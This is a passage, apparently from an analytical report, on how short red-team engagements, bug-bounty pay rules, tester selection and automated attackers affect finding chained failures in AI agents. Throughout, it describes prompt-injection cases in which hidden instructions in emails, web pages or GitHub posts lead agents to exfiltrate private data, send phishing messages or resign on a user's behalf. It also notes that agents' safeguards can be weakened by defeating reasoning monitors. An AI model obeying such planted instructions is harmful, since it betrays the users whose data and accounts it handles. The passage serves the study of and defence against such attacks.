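Research on agents is uneven in a way that fits their argument. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% covered manipulation of the model's inputs, while only four papers (4.7%) covered flaws in how the agent acts, such as misuse of tools or escape from a restricted environment. The review attributes much of agents' insecurity to weak separation between an agent's layers, which lets a problem in one spread to the next.

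But academic papers are a poor guide to what companies buy, and Majumdar and colleagues do not measure how many commercial red teams test only the model. The Comet audit started with the system, as their argument recommends. So did some of the work in OpenAI's partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, which tested safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. By examining the product end to end, the institute found configuration flaws that could let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

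Their remedy is also far too big for a short contract. It covers seven stages of a system's life and includes questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, which an outside tester can hardly settle in a week. They acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to systems that behave unpredictably. For a buyer of brief tests, the useful advice is narrower. The scope should include the connections between components, and someone on the team should be responsible for combining findings.

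The scope of monitoring matters for the same reason. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the tool look for private data and send it to an attacker. Because the tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, the transfer might not appear in the logs of the user's browser or employer. A company that tests only its own network could miss the theft.

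Even an engagement that finds one chain may miss related ones. In August 2025, four months after the Comet audit, researchers demonstrated an attack called IdentityMesh, which Brodt and colleagues include in their collection. An instruction on the code-sharing site GitHub led Comet to take data from the user's Gmail and send phishing messages. The harm was partly the same as in the audit's finding, but the entry point was different. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes further attacks on Comet through links and screenshots, and reports that Perplexity allegedly dismissed one set of reports as having "no security impact". The audit may have missed these weaknesses, its scope may have excluded them, or Perplexity may have introduced them later. Readers cannot tell which without the contract and the version the auditors tested.

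### What the published cases leave out

Short engagements have found multi-step failures in several cases, so they can find more than shallow failures. Showing that a company can rely on short engagements to find multi-step failures would also require knowing how many engagements looked for such failures and found none, and companies seldom publish that number.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose five of 100 short tests find a chain, and companies publish three of those five and two of the 95 that found none. Three of the five published tests then found a chain, so a reader might conclude that short tests find chains 60% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

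In most of the newer cases, a security company announced its own success without saying how many other products it had attacked unsuccessfully. In July 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reported a discovery by Rein Security. In August, Novee showed that a single GitHub post could compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the agents were running in the developers' own repositories with default settings. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) covers flaws in Meta's Muse that made it possible to steal conversations and take over a cloud machine.

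Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The time between these attacks does not show how long each team needed to develop its attack.

Pwn2Own, a three-day hacking contest held in Berlin in May 2026, is a clearer example. The targets included the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Contestants may spend weeks preparing an attack before they arrive, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The organisers received more entries than they could admit, and an unexpectedly large number of contestants then withdrew. Of the five teams that attacked Codex, only one failed outright, though another used a flaw that someone had already reported. The results are good evidence of what teams can do with a prepared attack, but they provide almost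 no evidence of what a team could find in three days without preparation.

Even the more open studies omit many failed attacks. Shapira and colleagues describe several attacks that did not work, but they did not document every unsuccessful attempt or try to estimate how often agents fail. Their two-week study shows that certain chains exist, but not how many hours a tester should expect to spend finding each one.

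One of the few published short tests to find little was of ChatGPT Agent, the product in which CAISI found its chain. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested it for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities. The two results aren't directly comparable, since FAR.AI was assessing the product's safety mechanisms and may not have been looking for the same kind of attack. But a company that saw only FAR.AI's list of vulnerabilities could have thought the agent fairly secure. FAR.AI also warned more broadly that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that an attacker who defeated that monitoring might meet little further resistance.

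## How do payment rules change what testers look for?

A tester with three weeks to attack an agent can look for simple failures, which they will probably find, or for a chain of failures that may not exist. How the company pays strongly affects that choice, so testers can miss chained failures even when they have the skill and access to find them.

### One tester, three weeks

Suppose a tester has three weeks, or 120 working hours, to attack the office agent. They can find a simple failure every ten hours, or 12 in all, but each has a 40% chance of having already been reported. Or they can spend the whole time on a single chain, with a 10% chance of completing it and, if they do, a 30% chance that someone else reports it first. These numbers are invented, though 40% is close to the share of duplicates on real bounty platforms.

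Under a bounty that pays only the first to report, with $500 for a simple failure and $20,000 for the chain, the expected pay for the simple failures is

12 × 0.6 × $500 = $3,600,

and for the chain it is

0.1 × 0.7 × $20,000 = $1,400.

The chain is worth 40 times as much as a simple failure but is still the worse choice. The company would have to offer about $51,000 to make the two equal. Even then, a tester who worked only on chains would wait an average of 14 such windows, most of a year, for each payment, and many people would want more than $51,000 to accept that risk.

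Here is the same tester under five schemes.

| Scheme | Terms | Expected pay, simple failures | Expected pay, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day rate | $800 a day for 15 days | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Payment per finding | $500 each, duplicates included | $6,000 | $50 |
| First-to-report bounty | $500 or $20,000 | $3,600 | $1,400 |
| Leaderboard | $10,000 for the top score; 1 point per simple failure, 20 for the chain; a rival has 15 points | $0 | $1,000 |
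| Payment for a stated goal | $50,000 to anyone who gets a change into the code repository | $0 | $5,000 |

A tester on a day rate earns the same whatever they find, so other motives decide what they look for. They want the client to hire them again, and an empty report may look like poor work. It is therefore safer for them to find a few simple failures in the first week and search for chains only after that, if at all. But a day rate is also the only one of these schemes that pays for a search that finds nothing. The client can therefore have the tester spend two of the three weeks on chains and record what didn't work, although a careful search that finds nothing is hard to tell from a lazy one.

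A flat payment per finding gives testers almost no reason to look for a chain of weaknesses, because the chain counts as one finding. It also gives them a reason to split one weakness into several reports. Paying more for severe findings encourages testers to look for chains but doesn't discourage splitting.

First-to-report bounties also make testers race each other, so a self-interested tester starts with the easiest failures, because other people are about to report those. The rising reward that Ozment proposed would do little to change this within three weeks unless it rose very fast.

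The race also affects when a tester reports a half-finished chain. Suppose the tester discovers in the first week how to plant a false rule in the agent's memory, which pays $500 as a simple failure and raises their chance of completing the $20,000 chain to 25%. Keeping quiet and continuing is then worth 0.25 × 0.7 × $20,000 = $3,500, more than the $500 for reporting, so the company doesn't hear about the memory flaw for another two weeks. If the chain paid only $2,000, keeping quiet would be worth $350, and the tester would report the flaw at once. The company might then fix it, and nobody would learn what larger failure it could have led to. A company could avoid both outcomes by paying for the first link immediately and promising the larger reward if the same tester later completes the chain on an unpatched copy.

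Leaderboards encourage testers to gamble when they can't win any other way. The tester in the table can beat the rival's 12 simple failures only by completing the chain, while the rival, who is ahead, should keep collecting simple failures. This depends on how the contest awards points, since nobody would try a chain that earned only one. The 2025 contests mostly rewarded participants for reusing a trick in new places or, for the shortest-prompt prize, for shortening one that already worked.

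If testers are paid for reaching a stated goal, only the chain is worth looking for. But if the $50,000 went only to the first person to succeed, its expected value would fall to $3,500, slightly less than the tester could earn from simple failures in someone else's bounty, so they might not take part. A prize for the first success also gives everyone a reason to stop once someone has won it, so it may reveal only one route to the goal.

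### When Google tripled its top reward

Real testers have motives besides money, so they may not respond to prices as this arithmetic suggests. The best evidence comes from *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* by Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google and had access to its internal records. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010, an increase of roughly 200%, but left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Rewards in this programme had barely changed since 2013.

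The researchers used an event study, comparing outcomes before and after the increase. They counted vulnerabilities by month from January 2023 to December 2024, excluding duplicates and any from special grants or in-person events. That left 957 bugs from 487 bug hunters. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from two other Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed.

Google received an average of 12.94 more bugs a month after raising rewards in July 2024, a rise of about 37% (95% confidence interval 3.86 to 22.02). But that difference could reflect a trend already under way. To account for this, the researchers fitted one line to the months before the change and another to the months after, and estimated the jump between them at 10.08 bugs a month, with an interval from −8.01 to 28.16. That range includes both a large effect and none, so there is no firm evidence that higher rewards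 increased the total.

The results were much stronger for the most valuable bugs. Google's reviewers grade a bug by tier, which reflects the importance of the affected system, and by severity, which describes the attack itself. They also label reports of exceptional quality "high merit". For each kind of bug, Wang and colleagues calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in their average reward. An elasticity above 1 means that the number of bugs grew faster than the reward. High-merit bugs rose by 211% and their average reward by 157%, so their elasticity is 1.34.

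| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

Other numbers in the paper imply only about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it, which helps explain the very wide interval. Two more bugs in the earlier period would have cut the elasticity from 7.24 to roughly 5. The direction is fairly secure, since the low end of the interval is 2.20 and the jump at July 2024 was statistically significant for this group. For high-merit reports the interval includes 1, so their number may not have grown faster than the reward.

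Another reason to treat the elasticities cautiously is that the average reward paid depends partly on which bugs people happen to find. It rose by 76% in the two comparison programmes, although Google had not changed their posted rewards. A calculation that divides by this average therefore does not isolate how people respond to a price.

Wang and colleagues caution that six months may be too short to see the full response, because valuable bugs can take months to find. They add that the number of bugs available to find could have changed, as could offers from exploit brokers, who buy flaws for private use. Google also split its cloud products into a separate programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted researchers. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, leaving 500 bugs from 266 researchers, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rises in top-tier and high-merit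 bugs remained.

Much of the extra high-value work came from existing participants. Top-tier and high-merit bugs made up a larger share of what Google received, while the share from Tier 2, a middle tier, fell by about half. Experienced researchers seem to have moved to better-paid targets. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, though a small group of them were unusually productive. The study suggests that most participants come across bugs incidentally and need only enough money to make a report worth writing, while a minority treat bug hunting as a serious source of income and choose targets that pay more.

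That supports the idea that a company can redirect skilled testers by paying more for what it wants, but it is weaker evidence that higher pay produces attacks that chain several steps together. A top-tier bug affects an important system, but it may need only one step, and the study did not count steps. Higher pay had the least effect on severity, the grade that describes the attack itself. The additional bugs were also expensive. On the paper's averages, Google's monthly rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or about $11,500 for each additional bug.

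### What AI companies pay for

Google's increase concerned ordinary vulnerabilities. Companies divide AI agents' failures between programmes, and the reward for a failure depends heavily on which one accepts it.

| Programme | What can earn a reward | Top reward | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in its software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Risks that are not security vulnerabilities, which go to the safety bounty |
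| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other harmful actions by agents | $7,500 at launch | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak on a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Work by anyone OpenAI has not accepted |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions or data theft through an AI product | $20,000 or $30,000, depending on the report | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, and prompt injection in itself |

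OpenAI made the security bounty more generous in November 2026. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional ones still earn up to $100,000, a maximum that OpenAI had earlier raised from $20,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*). A good report earns a multiple of the base reward, partly because a reliable demonstration shows engineers when an attacker could use the flaw and what damage it would do. This favours testers who investigate what a flaw could lead to after they find it.

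A five-tier loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses to established researchers, which should weaken the incentive Maillart and colleagues found for researchers to switch programmes after the first few bugs. Bonus pools for newly launched features have the opposite effect, drawing people to new code for a short time. OpenAI also agreed to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days, a sensible precaution because testers who expect rewards to rise have a reason to wait if they gain nothing by reporting early.

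The day before Pogorelec's report, OpenAI announced a different arrangement, a "security sprint" in which researchers from the company Cathedral will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI pays the researchers for their time rather than for each finding, they have no reason to hide a half-finished chain from the people they work with.

OpenAI (2026) opened the safety bounty in March. It covers agents hijacked by an outsider's text, agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other agent behaviour if the harm is plausible and material. It excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on particular harms. Staff may move a report between the safety and security programmes. The safety bounty opened at $7,500, and the security bounty's ceiling is more than 13 times that, so a self-interested tester will look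 for failures that include a conventional software flaw. They may neglect a chain like the office agent's, in which every component works as designed.

The rule that a hijack must work at least half the time also makes it harder for chained attacks to qualify than for single-step ones. A single step has to work only 50% of the time, but each step must work about 79% of the time in a chain of three independent steps, and about 87% in a chain of five. The chain that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would have been borderline under this rule.

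SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope. Yet OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives examples of qualifying bugs that depend on them, such as a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door or one that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. Google probably pays for the harm an injection causes, not for the injection alone. A tester who makes an agent say something odd therefore earns nothing until they find out what else it can be made to do, which gives testers a mild incentive to chain an injection to a harmful action.

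Google's earlier criteria for AI flaws, in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, also excluded flaws the company already knew about. Such a rule saves money, but outsiders can't see the company's list of known flaws, so they can't estimate their risk of working for nothing.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks gives a higher rating to findings that combine, so it would also encourage testers to look for chains if rewards follow the ratings. In November 2024, during the last two months of Wang and colleagues' study, Microsoft announced the Zero Day Quest, an event with set dates, to attract research on its AI and cloud products. If the event drew researchers away from Google, the effect of Google's higher rewards would look smaller in the study than it was.

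### Paying for a complete chain

The clearest rewards for chaining flaws together are in ordinary software. In spring 2026 Google cut the base reward for memory-safety flaws in Chrome to $500, and researchers complained that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous level. But SecurityWeek reported that a full chain of flaws that breaks through the browser's defences could still earn up to $250,000. The gap is wider for phones. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* describes a reward of up to $750,000 for a complete attack that needs no action from the Pixel's owner, and up to $1.5 million if the attack persists. Apple also raised its rewards for the most advanced attacks in 2025.

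In the three-week example, the chain had to pay about 103 times as much as a simple failure to be worth attempting. Chrome's full chain paid up to 500 times the base reward after the spring cut. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in October Google raised the base to $2,000 and added rewards of up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws. The ratio fell to 125, still just above the threshold. With a top reward of $7,500, OpenAI's safety bounty could exceed the threshold only if its simple findings paid less than about $73.

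*Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that XBOW collected Chrome's largest reward that month for its six-day, AI-assisted chain. XBOW also gained publicity, so the case doesn't establish that the reward was the reason for the work. It does suggest that the reward needed to justify such work can change quickly. If AI assistance cut the time for the invented chain from three weeks to one, with the same odds, the tester could attempt three chains in the window, and the reward needed to justify the work would fall from $51,000 to about $17,000.

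Google now also offers $250,000 for gaining what Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, describes as full administrative control in its cloud service. Leaving the route open in this way solves a problem with the 2025 competitions, where the organisers had to choose the entry point and the harmful action. A company with an office agent could offer a prize to anyone who starts with only an outside email address and gets a change into its code. The company wouldn't need to know beforehand that the agent's memory was part of the route.

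An unclaimed prize may mean that the agent is secure, or that nobody thought the odds were good enough to try. Testers who nearly succeed also have no reason to report it unless partial success pays. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten questions in a biological and chemical challenge, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts. Smaller awards for partial success were at OpenAI's discretion. The fixed second prize is a better incentive than the discretionary awards because testers can work out what an incomplete result is worth before deciding whether to start.

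### Rules against bad reports

Generous rewards attract bad reports as well as good ones, because an invalid report may cost the sender almost nothing to write. Suppose a tester's AI tool produces reports for $1 each, 2% of them are valid, and a valid one earns $500. Each report earns $10 on average, so the tester profits by sending as many as possible. If triage costs the company $50 a report, it spends $2,500 on triage for every valid report, five times the reward.

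Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags analysed this conflict of interest in a 2016 paper on invalid reports. With Malbari, they later studied the written rules of bounty programmes in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (2018). A simple remedy would be a deposit that the sender loses if the report is invalid. With a $10 deposit, the tester above would lose an average of 80 cents per report and would stop. A careful tester whose reports are valid 60% of the time would lose an average of $4 in deposits per report but earn an average of $300 in rewards.

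Another remedy is to accept reports only from people with a good record. This reduces the number of reports but excludes talented newcomers, and it may discourage testers from looking for attacks that chain several steps together. A tester who needs to keep a high share of valid reports will prefer a failure that works every time to a five-step attack that staff might fail to reproduce. Companies that adopt this rule could exempt reports that include a recording of the attack.

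In 2026 companies mostly responded by lowering rewards or restricting entry. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google dropped some Chrome bonuses and asked for concise reports with little more than a way to reproduce the flaw. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google also paused its open-source bounty, the most drastic of these changes. Discussing that pause on the blog of the security company Xint, *Google stopped paying for tails* (Martin, 2026) argues that reports have become a commodity and that the valuable work is now validating and fixing flaws. Xint sells tools for finding and checking bugs, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with OpenAI's decision to pay more for a reliable demonstration.

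### Legal protection and secrecy

Testers also consider their legal risk. Breaking into a system without permission can be a crime, so many programmes promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. This promise tends to be least useful for chains, because it covers only the company that makes it, and an attack on an agent may start on a code-sharing site and end in somebody else's email service. OpenAI accepts reports about agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, but only if the testing complies with the terms of any third party involved. A cautious tester will stay inside OpenAI's own products, even if the most serious failures lie in the connections to other services. Contracted testers are in a better position because the client can build copies of the outside services or get permission from their owners in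 advance.

Secrecy terms can protect dangerous findings and give testers more access, but they can also deter researchers who want to publish. OpenAI (2026) requires everyone in its biology bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is easy to justify when a successful report could help someone make a weapon. Such agreements can also give testers access that a company would never offer the public, such as the models without guardrails in Gray Swan's private contests. But for many researchers, publication is part of the reward. Someone who hopes to build a reputation like Rehberger's through published findings has little reason to join a secret programme unless the pay makes up for being unable to publish.

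## How much depends on which testers take part?

A company can set its rewards well and still learn little from a short engagement if the wrong people take part. A small minority of testers usually makes most of the findings, and finding a chained failure may require a combination of skills that few people have.

In the 2025 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people attacked AI agents with hidden instructions. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 made about 88% of the attempts and about the same share of the successful attacks. The top 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with about 80 attempts and two or three successes each for the other 414.

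### Five testers at random

Suppose a company had hired five of the 464 at random. The chance that none of them came from the top 50 is

(414/464) × (413/463) × (412/462) × (411/461) × (410/460) = 56%.

One person's absence can matter too. Five groups of nearly identical attacks worked across several scenarios, and each of the four that covered the most scenarios came entirely from a single participant. One of these participants wrote the simulation template, which worked in the most scenarios.

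| Testers hired at random | Chance of nobody from the top 50 | Chance of including the simulation template's author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 32% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 10% | 4.3% |

The last column probably overstates how much depended on that one author. Dziemian and colleagues grouped attacks by the similarity of their text, which makes single-author groups more likely because people tend to reword their own prompts. Participants presented the task as a simulation, game or fiction in 9,263 attempts, so others may have had the same idea without finding wording that worked so widely. Without that author, someone else might have written a similar template, though perhaps not within three weeks.

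### Why hired testers are different

Companies that sell red teaming choose their testers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private tests by the Arena's top performers, whom it calls "hand-selected subject-matter experts". Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors directly from the Arena by June 2025 (Gray Swan, 2025). Even rough selection makes a team much more likely to include a top tester. If each hire had a 50% chance of coming from the top 50, only about 3% of five-person teams would have no top-50 tester.

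A ranking by successful attacks may mostly reflect who tried most often. If the 50 people with the most attempts were largely the same as the 50 with the most successes, about 3% of their attempts succeeded, much like everyone else's. They could still have been more skilled, since participants chose their own targets and the best may have picked harder ones. They could also have been less skilled than their totals suggest, if many of their successes were rewordings of one template. A better guide for hiring would be how often someone was the first to break a scenario, or broke one that nobody else could.

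Persistence that helps in a contest may also help less in a short contract. A typical member of the top 50 in the Arena made 4,800 attempts. At one attempt a minute, that would take 80 hours, so a 40-hour contract would leave time for only half as many. Software can speed up some of the work. One competitor Gray Swan interviewed used a 4,225-word jailbreak after asking Claude to write it as a fake system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

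At the other extreme, many participants find nothing. In figures covering 26 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 (26%) broke at least one model.

Bug bounties for ordinary software seem less concentrated. Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, traced 2,504 people through the public records of 82 programmes up to August 2015. About 60% had earned only one bounty, and the top 20% had earned 64% of all bounties. The other 80% therefore supplied more than a third of the rewarded reports, which is a good reason not to rely only on the top earners.

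### The skills an agent test may need

The office agent's chained failure ran from a shared document through the agent's memory to the company's code. A team would need several kinds of knowledge to find it.

Testers have to write text that the agent will obey, which can be closer to persuasion than to programming. Kahn reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Technical knowledge helps too. The third-prize winner in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, whose job involved training language models, tried the special markers that separate speakers in a conversation. A defence that used a language model as a judge could detect those markers, so the winner also tried web-page code, which contains many of the same symbols (MSRC published the account).

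Skill at one kind of injection may not carry over to another, so a tester who excels against a shopping assistant might be ordinary against a coding agent. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the three most successful strategies separately for agents with tools, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, appeared in more than one ranking.

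Web and cloud security skills matter once an injection works, because the attacker then needs a way to do damage or get data out. EchoLeak relied on a trusted Microsoft service to pass data on, and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent relied on two conventional software flaws. A tester whose skill is persuading models might not think to look for either route.

Knowledge of the agent's field helps testers recognise what would be harmful. Someone who has worked in purchasing would know which false rules about a supplier would look routine and which approvals they could affect. The Arena didn't test this knowledge, because the organisers had already chosen the harmful action, so a high rank there is little evidence that a tester could work out how to harm a hospital or a bank.

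Some evidence from AI developers' own tests suggests that experts find things others miss. CAISI's mixed team of specialists found an exploit chain in ChatGPT Agent, and expert red teamers broke a version of Anthropic's classifiers that had survived a bug bounty. Neither case isolates the effect of expertise, since these testers also had unusual access or automated tools. They were also experts in attacking systems, so their success doesn't show how much experts in other fields, such as nurses or accountants, would add.

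Even a large crowd of testers can leave a whole kind of attack, such as using other languages, almost untried. Gray Swan's sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, advertises a network of more than 23,000 people whose cultural and linguistic variety no internal team can match. Yet only 1,550 of the 271,588 attempts in the Arena, about 0.6%, involved switching languages or writing in one other than English. They succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts, but with so few attempts this is weak evidence that such attacks don't work. A company whose agent reads Japanese email should therefore hire a tester who writes Japanese.

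### How the best teams in a large contest divided the work

Few people will have all these skills, so the mix within a team matters. Cuevas and colleagues studied how successful teams handled this in picoCTF 2019, a free two-week contest with 124 security puzzles in six categories. The categories included cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Of 46,052 registered teams, 18,201 solved at least one puzzle and only 13 solved them all. The researchers invited all 25 members of the top five teams to 90-minute group interviews, and 17 took part.

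These teams recruited people by speciality and past results, and gave each specialist a category to lead. In the top two teams, members also had a second speciality so they could help a colleague who got stuck. A member of the fourth-placed team said the ideal team of five has two people for reverse engineering and attacks on compiled programs, two for web attacks and digital forensics, and one for everything else. The top three teams worked entirely online, and in two of them the members had never worked together before. This suggests that strangers can become an effective team within two weeks, which is encouraging for short engagements.

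The study is limited because the researchers interviewed only the winners, and thousands of weaker teams may have divided the work in the same way. The puzzles also came sorted into categories, and each had a solution. A chained failure in an agent has no category label, and two specialists may each miss it, so testers need to combine their findings as well as divide the work.

Hiring more people is an inefficient way to get the right mix. Suppose a test needs five skills, and one tester in five has each skill, independently of the others. The chance that five random testers have all five skills between them is

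(1 − 0.8^5)^5 = 14%.

Ten random testers would have a 57% chance, while five people chosen for their skills could cover them all.

A crowd of several hundred will almost certainly include every relevant skill. But if participants compete as individuals, they may never combine those skills. Cuevas and colleagues suggest that bug bounty platforms let hunters form teams, partly because teams might find more complex bugs, and call for a field study to test this.

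### Are there fewer capable testers?

Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, thinks fewer people are able and willing to test agents because the work now takes more technical skill. Fredrikson told Kahn in October 2026 that most AI products were chatbots when the Arena opened in September 2024. Some open-source models were broken within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break even the better-defended models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust. The Arena's online community grew to about 15,000 people and has not shrunk, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged.

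Fredrikson also believes that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still "probably" become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The redesigned Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates. In an earlier announcement, Gray Swan also appealed to "writers, lawyers, students", saying that some of its best red teamers had started without any formal background.

Both opinions suit Gray Swan's business. If good testers are scarce, the company's network of them is valuable, and it needs newcomers to keep that network going. The company also sells an automated attacker, which becomes more attractive when human testers are hard to find.

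The opinions may still be correct, and they don't contradict each other. People could become competent fairly quickly even if very few go on to discover new techniques. Participation in the 2025 contests fell from almost 2,000 people in the spring challenge to 464 in the later Arena. That seems to fit a shrinking pool of testers, but the Arena also offered much less prize money, was shorter and had a narrower subject, which could explain the whole drop.

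### New testers or the same ones again?

A company that buys several short tests a year can hire new people each time or bring the same ones back. The HackerOne data seemed to favour new people, because on average a researcher's findings in a programme fell steeply after the first. That average may not describe every researcher. Hata and colleagues found that most of the active hunters in their data moved between many programmes, but a smaller group concentrated on the browser projects Chromium and Mozilla.

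Roaming bug hunters and browser specialists seem to work very differently. Hata and colleagues surveyed both groups and received seven answers. The roaming hunters took at most half a day to find and report a bug, while the specialists typically took several days to a week. One specialist spent only a few hours of their own time but left computers searching for days or weeks. The specialists also tended to use the products themselves and to like the organisations behind them, whereas the roaming hunters were mostly interested in the money. Seven answers are too few to establish much, and browser bugs may take longer to find. But looking for a chained failure in an agent is probably more like the specialists' work than like spending half a day on an unfamiliar website.

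Replacing everyone for each test can use up much of the testing time. Suppose a company buys four ten-day tests a year, and a new team needs six days to learn how the agent works. Four new teams would have 4 × 4 = 16 days left for searching. If one team did all four tests and needed only a day to catch up each time it returned, it would have 4 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 31 days. The new teams would have to find almost twice as much per day of searching to match it. They might manage that with one-step injections, which require little knowledge of the system and benefit from new ideas, but it seems much less likely with chains.

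Replacing only part of the team each time is a reasonable compromise. If the returning members could teach the newcomers the system in three days, the company would still get 4 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 25 days of searching. The newcomers could spend their first day attacking the agent unbriefed, so that they try their own ideas before hearing everyone else's.

The returning members should also pass on which attacks failed. In the two-week study of live agents, an impostor succeeded in a new channel after the agent had refused the same trick in an old one. A newcomer who receives only a list of successful attacks would not know that the refusal depended on the channel. Some of this knowledge will go out of date, especially when the company replaces the model, but knowing what the agent can read, remember and change should stay useful for longer than knowing any particular injection.

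## Can automated attackers make up for a short engagement?

A company that can't afford more testers or more days can use software for much of the repetitive testing. An automated attacker is a program, now usually built around a language model, that attacks an agent without a person writing each attempt. It can run overnight, and the company can run it again whenever the agent changes.

Most automated attackers work in a loop. A language model writes a candidate attack, such as an email with a hidden instruction for the office agent. The program puts the email in a test inbox, gives the agent an ordinary task and records what it does. A scorer, which may be a few lines of code or another model, rates the result, and the attacking model uses the rating to write its next version. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model to produce more attacks like those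 that scored well.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against this agent. The model could send a draft attack to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model often revised and retested a draft several times. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's reasoning, so its attacker had information that no outsider would have.

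According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red teaming had found only simple failures, such as a single unwanted tool call. The trained attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting "tens (or even hundreds) of steps". It also used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. In one example, it planted an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

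The steps in this account are the agent's own actions, such as opening messages and clicking buttons, and a single planted email can trigger them all. The office agent's chained failure also needs a saved memory and a second person's permissions. The comparison with people is also one-sided, because OpenAI doesn't give the size of the human campaign or list anything that people found and the software missed.

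OpenAI has since published little that would let outsiders judge the result. VentureBeat compared safety documents in June 2026 and found that GPT-5.5's system card had one prompt injection score, for known attacks arriving through connected services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Later that month, Willison noted that GPT-5.6's card had a short section on injection. Anthropic publishes much more, including how the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying.

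### What a hundred attempts reveal

Anthropic's system cards often give the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports such figures from a Gray Swan benchmark. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises results for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The last column below shows what the chance of at least one success would be if every attempt were independent and as likely to succeed as the first.

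| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If all attempts were equally likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% after 10, 99% after 100 |
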